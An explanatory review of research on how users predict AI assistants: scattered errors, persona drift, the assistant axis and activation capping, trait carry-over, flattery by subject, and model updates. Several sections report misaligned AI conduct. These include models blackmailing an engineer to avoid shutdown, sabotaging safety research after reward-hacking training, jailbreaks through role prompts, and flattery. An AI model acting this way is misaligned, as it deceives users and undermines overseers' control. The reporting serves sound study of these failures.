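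One possible reason is that a customer-service agent can take only a few valid steps however the customer phrases a request, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different web search. This doesn't explain every result, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more accuracy on the airline tasks than on GAIA.

The measure could be too harsh, because GPT-4o may sometimes have dropped an important detail when rewording a task, which would have given the agent a different task. It could also be too lenient, because it compares only average accuracy. If rewording made ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the measure would show no effect, though a user would notice both changes.

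A model's weak spots are harder for users to learn because its answers can depend on how a question is worded. Someone who asks an assistant about her pension and gets a wrong answer may decide that it is bad at pensions, when it would have answered correctly if she had worded the question differently. She can check by rewording the question.

### Systematic and scattered errors

An error is systematic if a model makes the same mistake each time, and scattered if its answers vary around the right one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

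error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers calculate the share of total error that comes from variance. This share ranges from 0, when every error is systematic, to 1, when every error is scattered. When a task can only pass or fail and the error is squared, the share equals the chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. By that measure, about a quarter of Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures in the agent study were scattered.

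Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all now superseded. The questions covered science, programming and how an AI should behave. Errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, but difficulty can't fully explain this. Among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning had more scattered errors and about the same accuracy.

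More capable models were not always steadier. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, scattered errors made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy, so systematic errors shrank at least as fast as scattered ones.

Users need different mental models for systematic and random errors. Suppose an assistant has to say whether a lease allows a tenant to leave early. If it always misreads a certain kind of clause, the user can learn to read that clause herself, but asking again will produce the same wrong answer and may reassure her. If it gets the clause right 70% of the time at random, she has no rule about clauses to learn, but she can ask in five separate chats and take the majority answer, which will be right about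 84% of the time. If the answers disagree, she will also know that something is wrong.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by averaging several of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging helps less with agents, because it can't be applied to actions they have already taken, such as sending an email. Asking a different model is another option, but the researchers cite evidence that the errors of more capable models are becoming more alike, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

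If these results hold for current models, users can learn that results from long, difficult tasks are more likely to change between attempts, even where they can't learn a model's particular weak spots.

### Instructions that fade

Character can also vary between runs. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time. A user is more likely to notice a change within a single conversation, where she can compare the assistant's manner with how it behaved at the start.

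Some of these changes happen because a model gradually stops following an instruction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, now a very old model, talked to a copy of itself and moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), later studies found that models also stop following limits set by the user and return to their default behaviour. A user who asked for short answers at the start may have to ask again.

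### The assistant axis

The default behaviour can shift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each. For each role the model played convincingly, they averaged its activations, and they did the same for its ordinary answers as an assistant.

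Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the assistant gives a direction, which the researchers call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model's activity is. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant's end, the models more readily took on other identities, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

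They then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant's end when the simulated user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved well away from it when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes this as a steady drift, but the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. In one conversation, Qwen at first played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After the user had asked for several ordinary explanations, its activity returned to the assistant's range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in about half of the reruns.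 Conversations can still drift gradually, because users respond to what the model has just written.

Distance from the assistant's end moderately predicted harmful answers (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52), and replies close to that end were very rarely harmful. Distance doesn't necessarily make a persona harmful, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used what they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activations, *v* the assistant axis and τ a chosen minimum, the software replaces *h* with

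*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along the axis. In plain words, a reply that falls below the minimum gets moved back up to it, and any other reply stays as it was. Qwen and Llama then gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get round their safeguards, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

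This is a large improvement, but such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful answers to a quarter or more of them. The 60% figure also comes from deliberate attacks. For conversations that went wrong without such an attack, the evidence is a few replayed examples. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that she was awakening its consciousness when it ran without capping, and was more measured with it. The models were small by current standards and did no extended reasoning, and the users were simulated.

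### Long coding sessions

The finding that coding keeps a model in character may not hold for sessions that last hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people using coding agents. They copied a session at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

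After the filler, a typical answer was that the model had no preferences. After real work, it was more likely to name Python and explain why. When the researchers tried one session on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work. The change appeared at the first measurement and didn't grow during the session. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to the kind of text they were given, much as Lu and colleagues found with the latest message.

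The size of the shift depends on who judges it. When Ding and colleagues compared judges from five model families, the judges disagreed even about whether the average change was towards the assistant or away from it. They agreed more about which models changed most. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

A model may start to say that it likes Python without becoming a worse programmer. But some older Claude models began to ignore an instruction to reply with only a single command, and several models wrote much longer replies. Newer models often kept to strict formats. Inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens once brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. The reminder included a statement that the model was an AI assistant without preferences, so it is unsurprising that it worked on questions about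 preferences. Repeating the instructions worked as well.

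## Does a trait seen in one kind of task carry over to others?

A programmer whose assistant always admits when its code fails a test may come to think of it as honest, and then trust it more when she asks about a drug. She is predicting how it will behave, and it may still know less about medicine than about code. If its honesty carries over, she can at least expect it to admit what it doesn't know. Experiments show that training a model in one kind of conduct can change how it behaves in very different situations. But some traits, such as flattery, are several times as common on one subject as on another.

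### One character behind many answers

The best case for her inference is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which develops an idea that many others had already discussed.

The theory starts with pre-training, when a model learns to simulate a great many characters, or personas. Pre-training text is full of real and fictional people, and to predict how it continues, a model has to predict what they will say and do. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can only write this if it keeps track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

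Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. When the model talks to a user, it writes the Assistant's lines. Training may make the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, but according to the theory it remains a character, much like those in the pre-training text.

The last step explains why a trait might carry over. When developers reward a reply, the theory predicts that the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message. Traits tend to go together in people, so training one behaviour should change others. Someone who admits that her code has failed is probably more likely than most to admit that she isn't sure about a drug. A model that learns to admit failed code should therefore also admit more often that it is unsure about a drug.

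### Cheating with and without permission

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that when researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. According to the theory it describes, the training moved the Assistant towards a subversive or malicious character because people who cheat unasked may well have those traits.

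The researchers then explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, and the wider misconduct disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The result is good evidence for the theory because the model practised cheating in both cases. If practice alone had caused the wider misconduct, asking the model to cheat should have made no difference.

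The strictest version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model initially assigns a 5% probability to the Assistant being devious and 95% to it being conscientious. These numbers and the others in the table are made up, except for the last column, which is calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

| Behaviour in training | Chance that a conscientious character does it | Chance that a devious character does it | Chance afterwards that the Assistant is devious |
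|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats unasked | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| Cheats when asked to | 90% | 95% | 5% |

Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes somewhat too far, but it shows how a few words in a prompt could change what a model learns from the same behaviour.

They also describe similar results from other researchers. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began expressing a wish to harm people. Again, this didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Using old bird names is harmless, so bad behaviour isn't the only kind that spreads to other tasks.

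Research on models' internal activity also supports this view. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this kind of misconduct, and the same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that researchers should trace such failures to a model's underlying behavioural state, not to individual prompts. Marks and colleagues warn that the internal evidence may be biased towards their view, because patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones.

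All of these experiments changed a model and looked at what else changed. But the programmer sees only a finished model, which its developer has trained on many subjects. Its honesty about code may come from a generally honest character, or from training that dealt specifically with failed tests. The theory supports her inference only in the first case.

### How much does the character explain?

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure whether they explain all of it. At one extreme of the views they describe, the model is an alien creature that plays the Assistant but has its own goals, so someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still be surprised by what the model does. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

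An intermediate possibility is that post-training teaches the model a simple way to choose between characters. A model trained to keep people engaged might switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if no character aims to be engaging. The character that answers the programmer's question about a drug might then not be the one she came to trust with her code.

The theory may also become less accurate as post-training gets longer, because the model has more opportunity to learn behaviour that doesn't come from any character in its pre-training text. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory did not become less useful, but they did not measure this.

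The theory also has to explain behaviour unlike any person's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a failed attempt to stay in character.

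One of their experiments suggests that preferences an assistant gains in post-training can affect text outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability exercise (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave each result about half the time across many versions of the experiment.

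### From giving advice to acting on it

Good conduct can also carry over to other tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it acted as an agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one dilemma, Claude could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced, misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

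The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of conversations. The table gives the size of each set in millions of tokens.

| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1% |
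| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

The last result is the most relevant here. In the training conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. In the tests, Claude faced the dilemma itself and could use tools to act on its decision. The training therefore carried over from advice to action, and it used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the training that most resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct.

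Training a model on cases similar to the test improved its behavior much less in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Someone who had seen Sonnet 4.5 only in dilemmas like those in its training would have expected it to behave better in other situations than it did.

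Carry-over seems to depend on whether the training includes good reasons. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work so well.

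The original problem is itself an example of a trait carrying over poorly. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was largely why the models misbehaved as agents. A user who had found Claude 4 scrupulous in conversation would have trusted it too much as an agent. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

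### From belief to decision

A model might also carry over the way it turns a belief into a decision. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases each of medical screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. In a medical case, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, it read what had happened in a game and judged whether a player was secretly the werewolf.

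Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. The prompts included questions about how likely the disease was and decisions such as whether to test the patient or take a bet. The researchers used some of the answers to infer a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the strength of the model's belief. They then predicted the model's other answers about the same case from *z*.

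To predict decisions in a domain they hadn't used to fit the formula, they assumed that

logit *P*(act) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and τ is the level of belief at which the instructions make acting worthwhile. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not is worth taking when the chance of illness is above a third, so τ is 1/3. In plain words, the further a model's belief is above the threshold, the more likely it is to act. β measures how strictly the model follows this rule, and α measures any general leaning towards acting or not acting. If α is 0 and the model thinks illness is 50% likely, it takes the bet 67% of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 5.

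Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from two domains and applied them to the third. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the formula still separated cases where the model acted from those where it didn't very well, and it explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in their decisions. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often chose differently when the same choice was worded as a bet.

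So someone who knew how a capable model turned a belief about kidneys into a decision could apply the same rule to its votes in Werewolf. The beliefs did not carry over, because the researchers inferred a new one for each case from the model's other answers about that case. The result also doesn't show that the beliefs were correct, since a model could act consistently on its beliefs and still be wrong about most patients.

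The study suggests that a user who wants to know what an assistant would recommend at different stakes can ask it for the probability of the event. For the best models, that single answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. It is better to ask in the same conversation, because in a separate test of two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on what the model had written while reasoning about it.

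### Flattery on different subjects

The clearest evidence that a trait can vary with the subject comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which used a version of Claude to classify about 38,000 conversations. Claude's rate of flattery was 9% overall, but 25% on relationships and 38% on spirituality.

Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of all the flattery, so the rate for everything else was only about 7%. Suppose a user has correctly noticed how often Claude flatters her when she asks about her career, savings and health. If she expects the same rate when she asks about her marriage, she will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly four. A user who knows Claude only from conversations about spirituality would overestimate the risk elsewhere and distrust a lot of deserved praise for her business plan.

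Most users would not know the rate even for the subjects they usually discuss. If Claude flatters in 7% of conversations on those subjects, there is about an even chance that ten in a row will contain no flattery. A user might then reasonably conclude that Claude doesn't flatter, and not expect it when asking about the subject where it does so a quarter of the time.

A steady tendency to give way could produce this gap if people pushed back more about relationships. Claude did flatter more when people pushed back (18% against 9%), and people pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations against an average of 15% for other subjects). But six more conversations with pushback per hundred, each nine percentage points more likely to include flattery, would raise the rate of flattery by only about half a point, while the actual gap is about 18 points. Pushback may be harder to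 resist when it concerns a relationship, or Claude may be too ready to believe a one-sided account, as Anthropic also suggests.

Training a model to show less of a trait in one kind of task may also reduce it in others. Anthropic used made-up relationship conversations to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview to flatter less. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had flattered, Opus 4.7 flattered half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and both new models also flattered less across the other subjects. We would expect this if flattery on different subjects had a common cause. But many other things changed between the models, and Anthropic does not claim that the relationship training caused the improvement.

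A comparison between models may therefore carry over to other tasks better than the rate at which one model shows a trait. If a new model flatters a user less about her marriage than her old one did, she has some reason to expect less flattery about her career too, though she still can't tell how much.

There may also be more than one kind of flattery. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds in 948 situations where a model was under social pressure. The replies were so similar that a program that saw only the text identified the right kind just 57.8% of the time. But inside the model, the three kinds corresponded to clearly different patterns of activity and arose at different stages of processing. Some of that difference may reflect the different situations. If the kinds are distinct, though, two equally flattering replies can have different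 causes, and training that removes one kind may leave another.

### Which traits travel best?

Developers have mixed results when they try to change a model's character. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training (training in good conduct) "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is credible because Lindsey helped to develop the persona selection model and leads work at Anthropic on why Claude misbehaves.

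This is compatible with the success of the advice training. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, and examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, the most obvious choice, worked poorly. A trait can carry over widely, but developers can't count on it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents devise training against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults in longer conversations and on a test that the agents had not optimised for. But this is a shorter step than the programmer's, because the new test still measured the same faults.

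On this evidence, a model's broad ethical outlook carries over best from one kind of task to another, particularly when training has taught it the reasons for good conduct or suggested that it is a certain kind of character. Capable models also seem to use much the same rule to turn beliefs into decisions in unrelated domains. How often a model flatters carries over less well, because it depends heavily on the subject and on what the user says. Questionnaire studies similarly found that honesty about confidence was fairly stable between conversations, while flattery was not. Good behaviour in chat is also weak evidence of how a model will act when it has tools and a goal.

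None of these researchers measured honesty about code and honesty about health in the same models, so the programmer's inference remains a reasonable guess. She can easily test it by asking about a drug she has made up. If the assistant describes the usual dose, she has learned that it can make up medical information even though it reports bugs honestly.

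## What happens to users' expectations when the model changes?

A user who tests an assistant with an invented drug learns only about the version she tested. Companies replace their models often and change the surrounding software between releases, so even an accurate mental model goes out of date. As in the example of the doctor's program, an update can raise average accuracy and still leave a user worse off. Users have sometimes noticed a decline before the company found it in its own tests, but they can easily be wrong about the cause.

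### Backward compatibility

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if programs written for the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues applied this idea to AI advisers, with the user's mental model in place of the old programs. An update is compatible with her mental model if the new version gets right everything that she trusted the old version to do and that it did correctly. Developers can't know what each user trusts, so the researchers also defined a score that compares the two versions directly:

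*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))

Here *h*₁ is the old version, *h*₂ is the new one, and *A* is 1 when a version's answer to task *x* is right and 0 when it is wrong. The score is the share of tasks the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

Suppose a user has 100 regular tasks. The old version gets 80 right, and she has learned which, so she lets it do those without checking its answers and does the other 20 herself. The new version gets 90 right, but fails at 8 of the 80 she no longer checks. The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90. The table uses the payoffs from the researchers' game, a gain of 4 cents for a right answer and a loss of 16 cents for a wrong one.

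| | Old version | New version, old mental model | New version, updated mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the assistant would get right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Tasks handed over | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Unnoticed errors | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Payoff (cents) | 320 | 160 | 360 |

After the update, the model's accuracy rises by ten points, but unnoticed errors go from none to eight and her earnings halve. She also still does 18 tasks by hand that the new version would get right. The update can't help her as long as she keeps her old mental model, because it improves only on tasks she doesn't hand over. Trusting the new version with everything would earn her only 200 cents.

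For language models, the score needs a baseline because sampling can change results even when the model has not been updated. In the agent tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated a success about 93% of the time, so it would score about 0.93 against itself.

### Updates in an experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested updates in a 150-round version of their game. After round 75, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, an adviser that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. Other players got an update that did introduce new errors.

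Players with the compatible update did better than they would have without an update. Those with the incompatible update did worse than if the adviser had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to expect errors. Their results stabilized with practice, but they saw after every round whether the adviser had been right, which many users of a real assistant don't.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this problem. The researchers trained small programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate overall, but its compatibility scores with the first ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. These scores may exaggerate the problem, because the first version was cruder than most products.

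To improve compatibility, the researchers changed what training rewards. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which is larger when a program gives the right answer a lower probability. They minimised

*L*_c = *L* + λ_c · *D*

where *D* is the new version's loss on cases the old version got right, and zero on all other cases. A larger λ_c makes new errors more costly. At first, compatibility improved with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could cost a good deal. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because it copied the old mistakes too.

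This method is harder to apply to an assistant because the developer must know which of the old answers were good. That is easier to judge for arithmetic than for a eulogy.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back within days as an option for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

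On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure doesn't measure how much those users relied on the model.

Even while GPT-4o was available, users couldn't count on it staying the same. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made the model too flattering. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

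Users welcome some new models and object to others. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts and compared those written before and after each release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. After Claude 4, negative posts fell by 10.5 points and positive ones rose by 5.3, although some of the praise was for Claude Code, which became widely available at the same time. Opinion of OpenAI partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mainly because complaints about GPT-5 died down.

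### Losing a working partner and losing a companion

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work and 27% described emotional attachment. Of the 501 posts that described at least one, 62% described only attachment, 20% only reliance, and 19% both. Comments quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) show a similar split, with some people mourning a companion and others complaining that the new model reasoned badly.

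Users who relied on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around them. The update to GPT-5 made much of that knowledge useless, but they could learn how the new model behaved if they had time. For users attached to a companion, such as the person who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," learning to predict GPT-5's behaviour would not bring that companion back.

Losing a model's company can be hard to separate from losing the ability to predict what it will do. Wu used a language model to sort 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that valued GPT-4o for personalised help or a shared history of working together, 63% also mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Someone who spent a year writing a novel with an assistant may miss both its company and knowing what it would do with a chapter.

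Both studies cover people who joined a campaign, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so these proportions may not hold for other users. The way OpenAI made the change may also have affected users' reactions. Lai found demands about users' rights in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" and about 15% of the rest, but only 31 posts used such words.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

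Users had complained about changes to ChatGPT before, in 2023, when many believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of the model's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

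The June version added formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. With that extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version, so the programs themselves had not become worse.

The result for primes is also less clear than it looks. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, reports a test on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March model nearly always said the number was prime, and the June model nearly always said it wasn't, so neither seemed able to tell the difference. But when Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, the March model still did well.

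The choice of numbers may explain both results. The reply used only non-primes with no factor below 30, but about 95% of non-primes in that range have such a factor. A model that tried a few small divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well in the revised study and badly in the reply's test.

The reply argues more broadly that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't mean it has lost an ability. A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for every update. Later training is cheaper and changes which abilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. The code results support this. But the reply also points out that this is little comfort to a user whose prompts have stopped working. Her mental model is about how the system behaves, so it is out of date whether or not the ability remains.

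Average scores can also hide how many of a model's answers have changed. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So in every 100 questions, the June version got between 4 and 8 wrong that the March version had got right, which gives a compatibility score of 0.91 to 0.95. Sampling probably explains some changes of this kind, but not all. On opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, compared with 3% to 7% when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice. OpenAI said that most measures had improved but conceded that performance on some tasks might have got worse, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

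### Complaints about Claude

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another sometimes gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer. The third could make the software discard the most probable token.

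The routing fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Users disagreed about whether anything was wrong because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others saw no problem.

These users had noticed a real decline, which Anthropic's tests missed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. A user who suspected it of doing so would have been wrong about the cause of the decline.

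A second round of complaints came in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to its products:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium to reduce delays.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
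- On 16 April it added limits on the length of replies to the system prompt. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The changes did not affect developers who used the models through its API, the interface for other companies' software. So a user who concluded that the model itself had become less capable would have been wrong, though she was right to expect worse results from Claude Code.

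A single user can notice a large change in a model but not a small one. A user would need about 40 tasks before the change and 40 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 50%, by the usual statistical standard. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the user would need about 2,900 tasks before and 2,900 after. Combined reports from many users can reveal a smaller decline, but they also include false alarms. In both episodes, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Companies are less likely to publish a long account of complaints that turned out to be unfounded, so these two cases don't show how often users are right.

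Users can also notice a change and describe it wrongly. Many #Keep4o posts complained that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times on each of three models. An AI judge gave GPT-4o an average empathy score of 8.7 out of 10 and GPT-5-mini 8.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice best left to a professional.

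Keeman and Keeman conclude that users perceived this shift in safety as lost empathy. Their experiment can't show that, because they didn't ask any users. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, and used their own scoring tool. Their scoring may have missed the warmth that people valued, and OpenAI accepted that the difference in warmth was real.

### Pinned versions, notice and release notes

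Developers can often protect themselves from model changes by pinning a version, which means asking the API for a dated copy of a model that the company doesn't update. But the company has to offer the right copy. According to Wu, OpenAI's latest dated copy of GPT-4o is from November 2024, so developers can't pin the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Pinning also keeps only the model the same, so it would not have prevented the faults of 2025, which affected the servers, or the changes to Claude Code in 2026.

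Most people use an app and can't pin a model version, so they depend on advance notice and a period when both versions are available. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations can keep some older models for a limited transition period, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend such an overlap for established models generally.

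An overlap helps users who test the new version on work they already trust the model to do. The user with 100 tasks could check a random 20 of the 80 she normally hands over. She would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eight new errors, which would warn her to check the rest. On average she would find only two, so stopping after the sample would leave most of the errors undetected.

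Release notes can help users know what kinds of changes to look for. OpenAI now describes changes in tone and conversational flow, which it says benchmarks don't always show. But a user who reads that a new model is more cautious on average, as Opus 4.7 was compared with Opus 4.6, still won't know which of her tasks will go differently. Users also may not act on a notice. Anthropic announced inside Claude Code that it had lowered the default effort setting, and it made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default even as complaints came in.

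The main argument against keeping old versions is that doing so also keeps their faults. In a conversation about self-harm with a simulated minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Users attached to GPT-4o might never notice this weakness, and they might be the ones who most need the newer model's better crisis recognition.

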